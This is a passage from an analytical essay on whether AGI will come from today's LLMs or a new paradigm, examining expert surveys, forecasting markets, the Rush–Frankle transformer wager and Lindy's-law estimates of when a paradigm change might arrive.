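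In the same survey, the median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. Many of those with low forecasts argued that the LLM paradigm could not supply the necessary creativity. But AI solved two of the problems within little more than a year.

These 277 experts were not mainly AI researchers. They were 97 staff of policy research organisations, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. The question was also indirect, since each person forecast what the panel would believe in 2030.

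Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert in LEAP's April and May 2026 survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of its happening by 2039, which implies an overall chance of about 20% by 2039. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the person.

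The experts also gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will have at least as much impact as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, which is close to the usual definition of transformative AI. They apparently thought AI could transform society without passing LEAP's test for AGI, although the comparison is approximate because one figure is an average and the other is a median.

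Neither number shows what the experts expected AGI to consist of. Someone might choose 2050 because they expect LLMs to improve slowly, AI to remain expensive to run, or researchers to need to invent something else first. A more useful survey would fix one definition of AGI, ask respondents to suppose that it exists by a certain date, and have them divide 100% among the five versions. A separate question could ask how much of the research they expect LLMs to have done. This would separate disagreements about timing from disagreements about design.

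For *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), Jensen, Danks and colleagues held roundtables with AAAI Fellows and other AI researchers and drew up six possible successors to the current paradigm: neuro-symbolic, neuromorphic (run on hardware that imitates neurons), embodied, multi-agent, human-centred and quantum AI. The group chose futures that were possible but "not necessarily likely", so its list is not a forecast.

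One item on the list is multi-agent AI, in which specialised agents divide up a task and check one another. Jensen and colleagues contrasted it with LLMs that work alone, but by late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 could coordinate more than a thousand subagents, all of them LLMs. Multi-agent AI, which had looked like an alternative to LLMs, had become part of version 2.

### What laboratory leaders and the transformer's inventors say

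The table covers four leading figures at AI companies and two of the eight inventors of the transformer, Łukasz Kaiser and Llion Jones. Kaiser now works at OpenAI, and Jones is chief technology officer of Sakana AI. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

| Speaker | Position | Nearest version |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (February 2026) | Computing power, broad data and training objectives that scale are still what matter most. Learning on the job may not prove to be a barrier. | 2 |
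| Łukasz Kaiser, OpenAI (November 2025) | Pretraining is a mature method, but reasoning models are a young one with much room to improve. | 2 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (2026) | Foundation models will be a key component of AGI or the only one. One or two more big innovations are probably necessary. | 3 or 4, possibly 2 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI (2026) | Researchers will find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessors, and today's models can help find it. | 3, with descent by authorship |
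| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence (November 2025) | Current methods will keep improving, but something important will still be missing. | Beyond 2, with no successor named |
| Llion Jones, Sakana AI (October 2025) | The field spends too much of its effort on transformers and should explore more widely. | 3 or beyond |

Nobody in the table defends version 1 or proposes version 5. People who want to build a system without a language model at its centre, such as LeCun and Sutton, now mostly work outside the largest laboratories. Marcus and Chollet would keep a neural network but combine it with symbolic programs, as in version 4.

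Altman expects a better architecture than the transformer, but that does not mean that AGI requires one or that he is a sceptic about LLMs. The last change of architecture suggests what he has in mind. Before 2017, many language models used recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and kept a running summary. The transformer replaced these networks, but developers still trained models to predict the next token. If the next change is similar, it will replace the transformer, and the new models will still be LLMs.

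Llion Jones of Sakana AI told a TED AI conference in San Francisco that he was "absolutely sick" of transformers and was cutting back his own work on them. He said competition and investment had pushed researchers into making small variations on one design, whereas the transformer came from people who had the freedom to explore. This is an argument about how to allocate research, not a forecast, and it would be reasonable even if transformers could reach AGI. Sakana also still works with transformers. Its Doc-to-LoRA method modifies the weights of an ordinary LLM.

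Sutskever and Amodei disagree more substantially about generalisation. Sutskever told Patel that models do impressively well on tests but make strange mistakes in use, such as introducing a second bug while fixing the first, then bringing the first one back. He suspects that companies design RL tasks to resemble the tests. He compares such models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it, but has a less successful career than a more broadly talented student who practised for 100.

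Amodei gave Patel a different account in the same interview series. He said that early language models, trained on narrow collections of text, generalised poorly, and that models generalised better once developers trained them on text from across the internet. He expects RL to follow the same course as companies add more kinds of task. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Millidge says that skills from RL generalise in practice, but Naam describes a large gap between benchmark results and ordinary work, which looks more like what Sutskever predicted.

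Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from where people draw the line between changing a paradigm and replacing it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines the current paradigm as pretraining a large transformer on human-generated data and then fine-tuning it, which produces a model with frozen weights. It classifies topics that many researchers already study using frontier-scale models as "evolutions" of the paradigm, and predicts that some of these will be necessary for human-level AGI. Paradigm shifts might include brain-like hardware, pretraining based on RL, or explicit representations of world models. Under these definitions, a researcher could believe that scaling alone won't produce AGI and still expect AGI to come from the current line of systems.

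### Interests and dates

Almost everyone in the table holds a view that suits their employer. Anthropic and OpenAI sell version 2 systems, and Amodei and Kaiser think version 2 can still improve a lot. Sutskever, LeCun, Sutton and Chollet think something important is missing, and each has a company or laboratory trying to supply it. This pattern makes a count of famous names on each side poor evidence. It does not show that anyone is insincere, because people also choose or found organisations that match what they already believe.

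Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. For example, Anthropic admits it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods and architectures can close the remaining gaps in choosing research goals, and LeCun accepts that systems can check their own programs and proofs. The concessions by Hassabis and Altman go less against their interests, because both run laboratories that could find the missing innovation themselves.

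University researchers also have an interest in the question, because few of them can afford to train a leading model and they would have little to contribute if scaling were all that remained. Jensen and colleagues defend federal funding for alternative paradigms and want to correct the impression that "AI is done, except for the scaling." Rossi works for IBM, which is not among the companies with the strongest models. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, she says that making neural networks larger will not fix their basic limitations, and points to models that solve Olympiad problems but fail at simple arithmetic. This example counts against version 1, but a version 2 system can use a calculator for the arithmetic.

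For the AAAI survey, timing matters more than the respondents' interests. Its respondents had known reasoning models for a few months at most, and none had seen GPT-6 Astra or an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's results give a rough idea of how much such people change their minds. The same participants rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74% of all participants moved by no more than one point.

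Experts who revise their views slowly can fall behind the facts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. If AAAI's members revise their views as slowly as LEAP's, a majority might still doubt scaling today, partly on the basis of systems that no longer lead the field.

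## Forecasting questions, prediction markets and wagers

AAAI's members could interpret "scaling up current AI approaches" as they liked, but whoever posts a question on a forecasting site also writes a rule for settling it. The people who answer can eventually find out whether they were right. The questions below come from two such sites, Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus users submit probabilities, and the site's headline figure is the median. Manifold users trade with play money called mana. A YES share pays one mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.64 mana corresponds to a 64% chance.

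### Questions about the first AGI

Metaculus user Matthew_Barnett asked the broadest question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* By October 2024, 267 people had answered, with a median of 95%. The mean was only 84.8%, so a minority gave much lower probabilities.

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, which covers versions 1, 2 and 3 and most of version 5. Even LeCun could have answered 95%, because a JEPA is a deep network. Only version 4 is hard to classify, since someone would have to decide whether a hybrid like the one Marcus wants is "based on" deep learning. The 95% is therefore a forecast that neural networks will remain central to AI, and it gives no particular support to LLMs.

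The closest Manifold question to the dispute over architecture is Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which traders priced at 51% at the start of February 2026. By the end of the month Manifold showed 44%. Its rule is unusually detailed:

- A network is a transformer if attention layers do more than half of the mixing of information between tokens. For hybrids, the measure is the number of parameters in the layers concerned.
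- A mixture of experts still counts if its experts use attention. Networks that mainly use recurrence, convolution or state-space layers do not.
- If several models work together, the creator of the market looks at the one that does most of the reasoning and planning.
- If the design is secret or ambiguous, the developer's own description decides.
- If nobody has built AGI by 2049, the market resolves N/A, which cancels the trades.

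This rule classifies systems by the types of layers they use, regardless of what they predict. LeCun recommends transformers for parts of his design, so a version 5 machine without a language model could resolve the market YES. A much more capable successor to Jamba with the same small share of attention layers would resolve it NO, even though its users would call it an LLM.

The rule also counts linear attention as attention but not state-space layers, although the two can do almost the same calculation, since both update a running summary with each token. The rule could therefore classify two similar networks differently because their developers gave the layers different names.

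The Manifold question "Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?" stood at 74% in June 2025. That is compatible with 44% on the transformer market, because LLMs could be capable of reaching AGI even if another kind of system got there first. The 74% is also hard to interpret because no event would clearly settle the question NO, whereas a single system that everyone accepted as both an LLM and AGI would settle it YES. If every LLM so far had failed, a supporter could still say that the next one would succeed, so anyone who bet on NO might never collect.

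Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?* had a price of 29% in June 2025. Under its rules, a network is "transformer-like" if it uses self-attention or a close approximation, even if its designers add recurrent connections, external memory or convolutional layers. This broad definition covers much of version 3. The market resolves NO if nobody has built a robotic AGI by 2100, so the price combines the chance that one is built by then with the chance that it is transformer-like. If traders put the chance of a robotic AGI by 2100 at 60%, the price implies a chance of about 48% that it would be transformer-like. Only eight people had traded, and one user asked what it means for a transformer to be "at its core" when it is one of many parts, which is the same difficulty as in version 4.

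Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* has a more useful set of answers. Its title comes from an interview with Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models and thinks the answer is "pretty clearly not".

| Answer | Price in May 2026 | Nearest version |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, transformers scale best | 7% | 1 or 2 |
| No, but they remain key, and the breakthroughs build on them | 50% | 2, 3 or 4 |
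| No, but the successor is still a large foundation model, such as a diffusion model | 5% | 3 |
| No, it takes a paradigm shift, such as JEPA | 38% | 5 |

Bettors in this market choose how different the successor will be, which a yes-or-no question about transformers leaves open. The idea is good, but the market is poorly executed. Nine people had traded a total of 127 mana, and the creator attached AI-generated rules for resolving the market YES or NO, though it has four answers. The 38% for a paradigm shift is therefore weak evidence of what informed people believe.

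### The Rush–Frankle wager

In 2022, Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, made a public bet with Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the state of the art on most benchmarked language tasks. Rush, whose line-by-line code guide *The Annotated Transformer* had taught the design to many researchers, bet that it would not.

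Rush gave two reasons in an interview with Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*. He was impressed by S4, an early state-space model that performed well on several tasks. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years and concluded that nothing important had changed, since the progress had come from data and pretraining. He wanted to know whether this would still be true five years later, and as an optimist about science he hoped a small laboratory could come up with something radically different.

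But Rush already expected to lose. Companies that train very large models have to plan their chips and software years ahead, so they avoid risky changes even if a better design exists. Engineers also adapt chips to the transformer because it works, which makes every alternative look slower. Rush suspects the transformer owes much of its success to how well it suits fast matrix multiplication, and said it would be a coincidence if the fastest architecture were also the smartest. Potts suggested Rush could still win if training became cheap enough for many more people to try other designs.

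Frankle, who later became chief AI scientist at the data company Databricks, has not changed his position. Redpoint titled its interview with him *Chief AI Scientist of Databricks Jonathan Frankle on Why New Model Architectures Are Unlikely*. According to a machine-made summary of the video on TubeGraph, he said that good architectures are very hard to find and that newcomers to AI wrongly expect the next one soon. He also allowed that the recurrent networks of the 1990s might have done well if companies had scaled them up as much as they did transformers.

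With less than four weeks left, Frankle will almost certainly win the bet. All frontier models used the transformer as of June 2026, according to Anthropic's essay on automating AI research. The only serious uncertainty is what counts as "Transformer-like". Rush said in 2022 that he would have to ask Frankle whether a diffusion model built mostly from attention layers would qualify.

The result will provide very little evidence about AGI. Even if S4's descendants had replaced transformers, the best systems would still have been networks that predict tokens, which is version 3. LeCun and Marcus can accept that transformers lead on language benchmarks in 2027 and still think transformers will never reach AGI.

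### Two forecasts of the same bet

Metaculus and Manifold both have a question on the wager. On Metaculus, will_aldred and elifland wrote *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art*, which opened in May 2024. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* uses Rush and Frankle's wording.

| Date | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 72% (13 forecasters) | |
| 2025 | 90% (16 forecasters) | |
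| August 2025 | | 56% (126 traders) |
| Autumn 2025 | 98% (19 forecasters) | |
| April 2026 | | 64% (129 traders) |

Low trading activity may explain why two estimates for the same proposition differ by more than 30 points. A trader who believed the 98% could have bought YES at 0.64 in April 2026 and expected a profit of about 53% within nine months. Such traders would have raised the price in a busy market, but only three new people had traded in this one since August, and total trading had risen only from about 23,000 to 25,000 mana. Traders also have little reason to look for neglected markets because they can't turn mana into cash.

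Metaculus also has few forecasters. The median rose from 72% to 98% as their number grew from 13 to 19, so a few newcomers and revisions could have moved it a long way. A median also hides dissenters, as the deep learning question shows, whereas on Manifold one determined trader with enough mana can hold the price down.

The wording is also unclear about hybrid models. One commenter asked whether a hybrid like Jamba, which includes state-space layers, would count as a transformer. The reply was that it would if it combined transformers with ordinary supporting parts, such as a document search, which doesn't address state-space layers. Another user asked Rush about mixtures of experts and reported that they count if the experts are transformers.

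Suppose a trader thinks there is a 25% chance that a hybrid will lead on 1 January 2027, and a 50% chance that Rush and Frankle would then refuse to call it transformer-like. That would lower 98% to about 86%, which accounts for roughly a third of the gap between 98% and 64%. The trader would need to be much more worried about the wording to justify 64%.

A similar pair of questions suggests that inattention explains much of the rest. In October 2024, Metaculus users gave an 85% chance that transformer-derived models would still lead language modelling in December 2025 (Matthew_Barnett, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*). Two months later, the price of Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* was 68%. Manifold's rule favoured YES, so the wording can't explain the lower price. A NO resolution required a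 change as large as the one from recurrent networks to transformers, and the creator promised to resolve a close call as YES. By the end of 2025, Metaculus stood at 94% and Manifold at 97%. Inattention may also explain why the wager's Manifold price was low in April 2026, and traders may correct it only as the date approaches.

One trader on the wager's market sold their NO shares because they expected researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on better RL methods instead (Manifold). This expectation fits version 2.

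### Fixed dates and hybrid models

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who studies machine learning security, thinks people should make predictions that could turn out wrong (*You should forecast the future of AI*, 2024). His example of a safe but useless claim is that AI can never reason. He prefers claims that events can refute, such as "an AI system will never beat a human at Go". He also wants people to attach a probability to each prediction, so that they can later tell a confident mistake from a guess. He wrote roughly 30 questions and offered to email people their old answers once a year until 2030.

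One of them became Manifold's *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use*. The resolution rule is based on the idea that a researcher from 2017 would recognise Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, as a transformer despite all the improvements. The market resolves YES for a given date if the best model would be recognisable in the same way as an improved Llama. Diffusion and state-space models count as new architectures. In November 2025 the price was 80% for 1 January 2027 and 52% for 1 January 2030. Four people had traded, so the 2030 figure could easily reflect one trader's view.

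This is a much better test than a question about the first AGI because Carlini's readers will get one answer in 2027 and another in 2030. It tests whether version 2 survives in nearly its present form. A NO in 2030 would favour version 3 if the new model still predicted tokens and version 5 if it did not, but the rule doesn't distinguish these cases.

Two Manifold markets about the end of 2027 show how noisy such prices are. In *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, ten traders put the chance that this model would be transformer-like at 63% in September 2025. The market's creator alone decides which model is most capable. In *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, six traders put the chance at 15% in April 2026, which implies an 85% chance that transformers stay dominant. The questions differ somewhat, but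 the 22-point gap probably comes more from the small number of traders than from a real difference of opinion.

A third market, on Manifold, concerns whether there will be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by the end of 2026. It was priced at 28% in May. It resolves YES only if a design is meaningfully different from an ordinary transformer, has a significant advantage over earlier LLMs, and roughly matches them on most tasks. An automated trading account put the chance at 75% because it judged that Mamba-3, a state-space model released in March, already met all three conditions. Another trader disagreed and told it to check the criteria again.

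They disagree about what parity means. An automated trader had earlier cited Nvidia's Nemotron-H, which replaces 92% of its attention layers with state-space layers and matches transformers on four benchmarks while running three times as fast. Such results show that a hybrid can equal a transformer of similar size, but not that it can equal GPT-6.2 Astra, and the market's creator cares about general usefulness.

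If a hybrid with Jamba's proportions became the best language model in the world tomorrow, that would affect each question differently.

| Question | Effect of a leading hybrid with mostly state-space layers |
|---|---|
| First AGI is a transformer | NO, if the hybrid is also the first AGI |
| Transformers lose dominance before 2028 | Does not count as a loss |
| Significant advance in architecture by the end of 2026 | YES, if it also meets the other two conditions |
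| Carlini's question | Unclear, because the rule mentions state-space models but not mixtures |
| The Rush–Frankle wager | Rush and Frankle would have to agree on an answer |

A reader who sees only the headline prices might think two crowds disagree about the future of AI when they disagree only about how to classify a hybrid system.

### How waiting distorts a price

A question about the first AGI can't resolve until somebody builds it, and traders who buy shares today may have to wait many years for their money. Let p be the probability a trader believes, r the yearly return available elsewhere and T the number of years until the market resolves. Buying YES is worthwhile only if

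price < p/(1 + r)^T

and buying NO only if

1 − price < (1 − p)/(1 + r)^T

Suppose every trader believes there is a 70% chance that the first AGI will be a transformer, expects to wait ten years, and could earn 5% a year on other markets. Buying YES is then worthwhile only if its price is below 43%, and buying NO only if the YES price is above 82%. Any price in between could persist, including the 44% from February 2026. A site can narrow this range by paying interest on stakes or lending part of them back. Without such measures, a long-dated price shows only that few people expected to gain enough by trading against it.

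Metaculus users don't have to lock up money, so this problem affects them less. But their scores also depend on an event that may be decades away, and they have little reason to revise old forecasts. Some of the 267 answers to the deep learning question may predate reasoning models by years.

The definition of AGI causes more trouble. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is about whether the system that meets Metaculus's definition will be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. In April 2026, its seven traders put the chance that the definition is too weak at 76%. If they are right, a system could count as the first AGI on one site but not on another.

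How AGI is defined affects forecasts of what it will consist of. If OpenAI has already reached AGI, as Brockman believes, then AGI is based on an LLM, because Astra has an LLM at its core. Hassabis's definition is much more demanding, so under it researchers may have many more years to invent an alternative to LLMs. Two traders who agree about every future system could still pay different prices because one of them expects the word "AGI" to apply sooner.

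### How to write a better question

A better question would replace AGI with a test, close on a fixed date, and offer an answer for each version. Here is an example, with an invented test:

**Which kind of system will first pass the Remote Work Test by 31 December 2030?**

1. **The test.** An independent organisation collects 200 projects that businesses have paid professionals to do on a computer, each taking between a day and a month, and keeps them secret. A system passes if clients who don't know who did the work accept its results at least as often as they accept professionals' results. The organisation tests the leading systems every three months and replaces any projects that leak.
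2. **The language model.** A network counts as a language model if its training included predicting the next or missing tokens in at least a trillion tokens of text. This covers diffusion language models.
3. **Attention.** A layer that compresses earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size does not count as attention, whatever its developer calls it. A network is mostly attention if attention layers hold more than half the parameters that mix information between tokens.
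4. **The planner.** If a system has several parts, the judges look at its logs and find out which part chose the next action in most steps.
5. **Secret designs.** Three judges, named before the question opens, may inspect the design in confidence. If a developer refuses, they choose the likeliest answer by majority vote within 60 days.

| Answer | Version | Example forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A. A language model that is mostly attention, with frozen weights, chooses the actions | 1 or 2 | 30% |
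| B. A language model with mostly other layers, or with weights that update in use, chooses the actions | 3 | 20% |
| C. The system contains a language model, but another part chooses the actions | 4 | 12% |
| D. The system contains no language model | 5 | 3% |
| E. No system passes in time | None | 35% |

Answer E lets the question resolve at the end of 2030 even if no system has passed. It also separates the forecast of when AI will succeed from the forecast of how. The example forecaster gives a 65% chance that some system will pass. If one does, the chance that it contains a language model is 62/65, or 95%, but the chance that it is today's kind of system is only 30/65, or 46%. A newspaper could therefore accurately describe this forecaster as either nearly certain or doubtful about LLMs.

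The judges would still find some systems hard to classify. Claude Code would fall under answer A, but for AlphaEvolve they would have to decide whether proposing programs or selecting among them counts as choosing an action. The organisation could reduce such disputes by publishing its rulings on ten existing systems before anyone makes a forecast.

Testing systems on computer work also favours those trained on text, which is unfair to LeCun. A companion question could keep the same five answers but use 200 household and workshop tasks, with every system controlling the same robot. If forecasters gave answer D 3% on the first question and 30% on the second, LeCun and his critics would know they disagree mainly about physical work.

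None of the markets described here covers descent by authorship, in which LLMs design their successor. A market on whether the first AGI is a transformer would resolve NO if LLMs invented an AGI with a different architecture. Another companion question could be whether AI agents proposed the main design change behind the winning system and ran most of the experiments that supported it. Judges would need the developer's research logs to resolve it, and the developer might refuse to share them, so the question would work best if a company agreed to the terms in advance.

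Forecasters must wait four years for a question that closes in 2030. Its writers could also open versions that close at the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029, with the same test and judges. The 2027 version would be easy to predict, since nearly everyone might choose E, but each closing date would show forecasters how the judges apply the rules before the larger stakes are settled.

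## Estimating the chance of a paradigm change from history

Forecasting sites collect opinions about whether something will replace the transformer. A cruder estimate, based on the dates of past breakthroughs, requires no view about how LLMs work. Scott Alexander made such an estimate in May 2026, in the Astral Codex Ten post that set out his family tree of AI systems. He was answering people who say AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too distant to worry about.

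### Lindy's law

Lindy's law says that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. In the version Alexander uses, if something has lasted t years,

P(it lasts at least s more years) = t/(t + s)

If something has lasted t years, the chance that it ends within another s years can be estimated as s/(t + s). That chance is 25% when s is a third of t and 50% when s equals t, so the median wait is as long as the time already passed. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the median wait for a comparable advance is nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. For modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of a comparable advance within a little over five.

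Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten) explains the law with a geyser. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers reads on a sign that this one last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour is unlikely, because the visitor would have to have arrived at the very end of a long wait. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. Alexander recommends the law only for people who don't understand the process.

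The formula also follows from a standard model of random events. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, assume that events arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ per year, so the chance of none in s years is e^(−λs). If one event happened t years ago and none has happened since, they give each possible rate the weight t e^(−λt). Averaging over all rates gives

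∫ e^(−λs) t e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s)

To get those weights, they have to add one imaginary event to the data. A single event with no successor doesn't include a completed wait between events, so by itself it can't show that the rate is above zero. One reader of Alexander's post complained that the method rests on a single data point, which if anything understates the problem. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* warns that this kind of rule usually overstates the chance of unprecedented events, and recommends starting from the record of similar cases.

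### Which comes first

Combined with a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, the law can help estimate whether it will descend from large language models. For example, a forecaster might give a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives in 3 years, 30% that it arrives in 10 and 20% that it arrives in 20.

| Arrival of transformative AI | Forecaster's probability | Chance that no advance comparable to the transformer comes first | Chance that none comes early enough, if a new design needs five years to mature |
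|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 50% | 9/12 = 75% | 100% |
| In 10 years | 30% | 9/19 = 47% | 9/14 = 64% |
| In 20 years | 20% | 9/29 = 31% | 9/24 = 38% |
| Overall | | 58% | 77% |

The five-year delay is roughly the time from the transformer to ChatGPT. With that delay, a design that produces transformative AI in three years would have to exist already.

Suppose one person spreads the probabilities 80%, 15% and 5% over the same three dates, and another spreads them 10%, 30% and 60%. The first person gets a 69% chance that no comparable advance comes before transformative AI, or 92% with the five-year delay. The second gets 40%, or 52% with the delay. They disagree about whether transformative AI will descend from today's LLMs even though they agree about how often the field changes. This is one reason people with short timelines tend to expect descent from LLMs more than people with long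 timelines do.

Forecasts of the date also depend on views about LLMs, since someone who thinks they lack an essential ability will expect a longer wait. The table, however, treats the date and the change of design as independent. If transformative AI takes 20 years because LLMs fall short, 31% is too high.

People who think a new paradigm is needed don't have to expect a very long wait, however. Byrnes, who doubts that LLMs will scale to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that he expects superintelligence in 5 to 25 years, though he was unsure about both ends of the range. Lindy's law gives a 36% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within 5 years and 74% within 25.

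### The choice of landmarks

The result depends heavily on which past events count. Alexander's list includes chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he leaves out the transformer and counts only two "kinks" in the history of AI, one around 2010 in the size of training runs and one around 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering.

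His readers proposed other landmarks, such as backpropagation in the 1980s (the method for working out how to change each weight) and AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network trained on graphics processors. Some said the transformer was only a clever improvement on earlier recurrent networks. One joked that people have lived without AGI for 300,000 years and should expect 300,000 more. Another, who suspects that AGI will need analog computers, estimated a wait of about 80 years.

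Sevilla and Erdil's formula can account for several landmarks. If the first of S landmarks happened T years ago, the chance that no new landmark occurs in the next s years is (1 + s/T)^(−S). With one landmark, this is Lindy's law. The last column below uses the estimates of the forecaster who gave 50%, 30% and 20%, and assumes that a new design needs no time to mature.

| Landmarks counted | Median wait | 25% chance within | Chance that no comparable advance comes first |
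|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 only | 16 years | 5.3 years | 69% |
| 2017 only | 9 years | 3 years | 58% |
| 2024 only | 2 years | 8 months | 27% |
| 2010 and 2017 | 6.6 years | 2.5 years | 51% |
| 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024 | 3 years | 1.2 years | 30% |
| 1967 and the four since 2010 | 8.8 years | 3.5 years | 57% |

Counting the 2022 and 2024 steps greatly shortens the wait, but it also lowers the bar for what counts as an advance. Human feedback and chain of thought left the transformer in place and turned version 1 into version 2. Another step of that size would probably improve LLMs rather than replace them, so the 27% and 30% figures are weak evidence about whether transformative AI will descend from LLMs. The rows that count only 2010 and 2017 are more relevant, but they rest on one or two events.

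With so few events, the imaginary event has a large effect on the estimate. Sevilla and Erdil leave it out of a worked example about earthquakes in Chile. Leaving it out here would raise the median wait in the 2010 and 2017 row from 6.6 years to 16.

The result can also depend on whether "on average" in Lindy's law means the mean or the median. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which is about how long signals from alien civilisations might last, uses the mean. If the mean remaining lifetime equals the present age, t, the chance of lasting s more years is (t/(t + s))², and the median wait for a successor to the transformer falls from nine years to 3.7. In Alexander's version the mean is infinite, because very long waits are too probable.

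### Testing the law on the past

One reader tried the law on earlier dates. In 2007, 40 years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a median wait of 40 more years and a 7% chance of an advance within three years. Modern deep learning arrived in three. In 2011, a year after deep learning arrived, the law would have given a median wait of one year and a 14% chance of a wait of at least six years. The transformer took six. The reader chose the dates to make the method look bad, so they don't show that it fails on average.

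Despite the same reader's objection, a sensible forecast can swing like this when the underlying rate is unknown. Another commenter gave the example of a video game player who keeps fighting the same monsters for a rare item whose frequency nobody has disclosed. The longer the player goes without one, the rarer the item probably is, and the longer the remaining wait should look. A passenger waiting for a bus that runs every 20 minutes is in the opposite position, since after 17 minutes one is probably close. Whether AI research is more like the game or the bus stop depends on how research works, and Lindy's law can't settle that.

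The physicist Carlton Caves makes a more basic objection to a version of the rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993. Gott argued that an observer has no reason to think the present moment is special, so there is a 95% chance that something will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. For the transformer, that means another 12 weeks to 351 years. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that this reasoning doesn't justify predictions once the age is known, because a forecaster must then combine the age with prior beliefs about how long such things last. For example, Gott's rule would give a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180, but we know that people don't live that long.

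Caves's objection is convincing, and it limits how much we should rely on the 58% figure. Much more is known about AI than about the mysterious geyser, including who is working on alternatives, how much money they have and how well their experiments are going. The calculation is most useful as a check on confident claims. Someone who is 95% sure that nothing will replace the transformer in 20 years, or that something will in three, needs strong evidence to depart so far from its result.

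### More researchers and automated research

Alexander thinks the law overstates the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI systems will soon add to it. He accepts that easy discoveries run out, but believes growth in the number of researchers roughly offsets this in most fields.

The size of the correction depends on how fast research effort grows. Suppose, for illustration, that effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and will continue to, and that Lindy's law applies to total effort instead of calendar time. The median wait for a comparable advance would then be another 2.7 years, the time the field would need to match all its effort since 2017. The chance of such an advance would reach 25% in about 13 months.

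This doesn't necessarily make descent from LLMs less likely, because more research also speeds up progress on LLMs. If the new paradigm and transformative AI both arrive sooner by the same factor, the chance that one comes before the other stays the same. The effect therefore depends on which kind of work speeds up more. AI agents still do best on well-specified tasks with a score, so for now automated research probably helps more with improving the existing design than with inventing a new one.

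### Advances that leave the language model in place

A new paradigm could also arrive before transformative AI without producing it. It might stay too expensive, work only for robots, or become one more component of an LLM-based system. One commenter on Byrnes's *Foom and Doom 1* expects AGI to be "extra stuff stapled to an LLM" (version 4), with the extra parts doing the work of the brain regions beneath the cortex.

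The illustrative forecast gives a 42% chance that a comparable advance comes before transformative AI. If half of those cases still end in a system with an LLM as its core or a major part, the chance of descent rises from 58% to 79%. If the forecast also allows five years for a new design to mature, the chance rises from 77% to 88%. Half is a guess, but any share above zero raises the chance. The 58% is therefore closer to the chance that today's basic design goes unchallenged than to the chance that transformative AI descends from LLMs.

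### How much delay a new paradigm would cause

Alexander's main conclusion is that even someone who is certain that AGI needs an advance as big as the transformer or deep learning should give a 25% chance that the advance comes within three to five years. Many LLM enthusiasts expect AGI to take about that long.

The advance would then need time to mature. Alexander says that companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and that the data centres now exist. A commenter replied that OpenAI's researchers were also running experiments that had to be done in sequence, and guessed that the same progress would still take at least a couple of years with today's computers. With a two-year delay, the chance of a working replacement reaches 25% in 2031, instead of 2034 with a five-year delay.

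Alexander also argues that laboratories will look seriously for a new paradigm only once scaling stops working. While each larger or better-trained LLM still improves, a company that pursues an unproven approach risks falling behind. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try existing proposals, after which progress resumes from roughly where LLMs stopped. He therefore thinks extrapolating LLM progress is the best way to forecast AI, even if LLMs never reach AGI.

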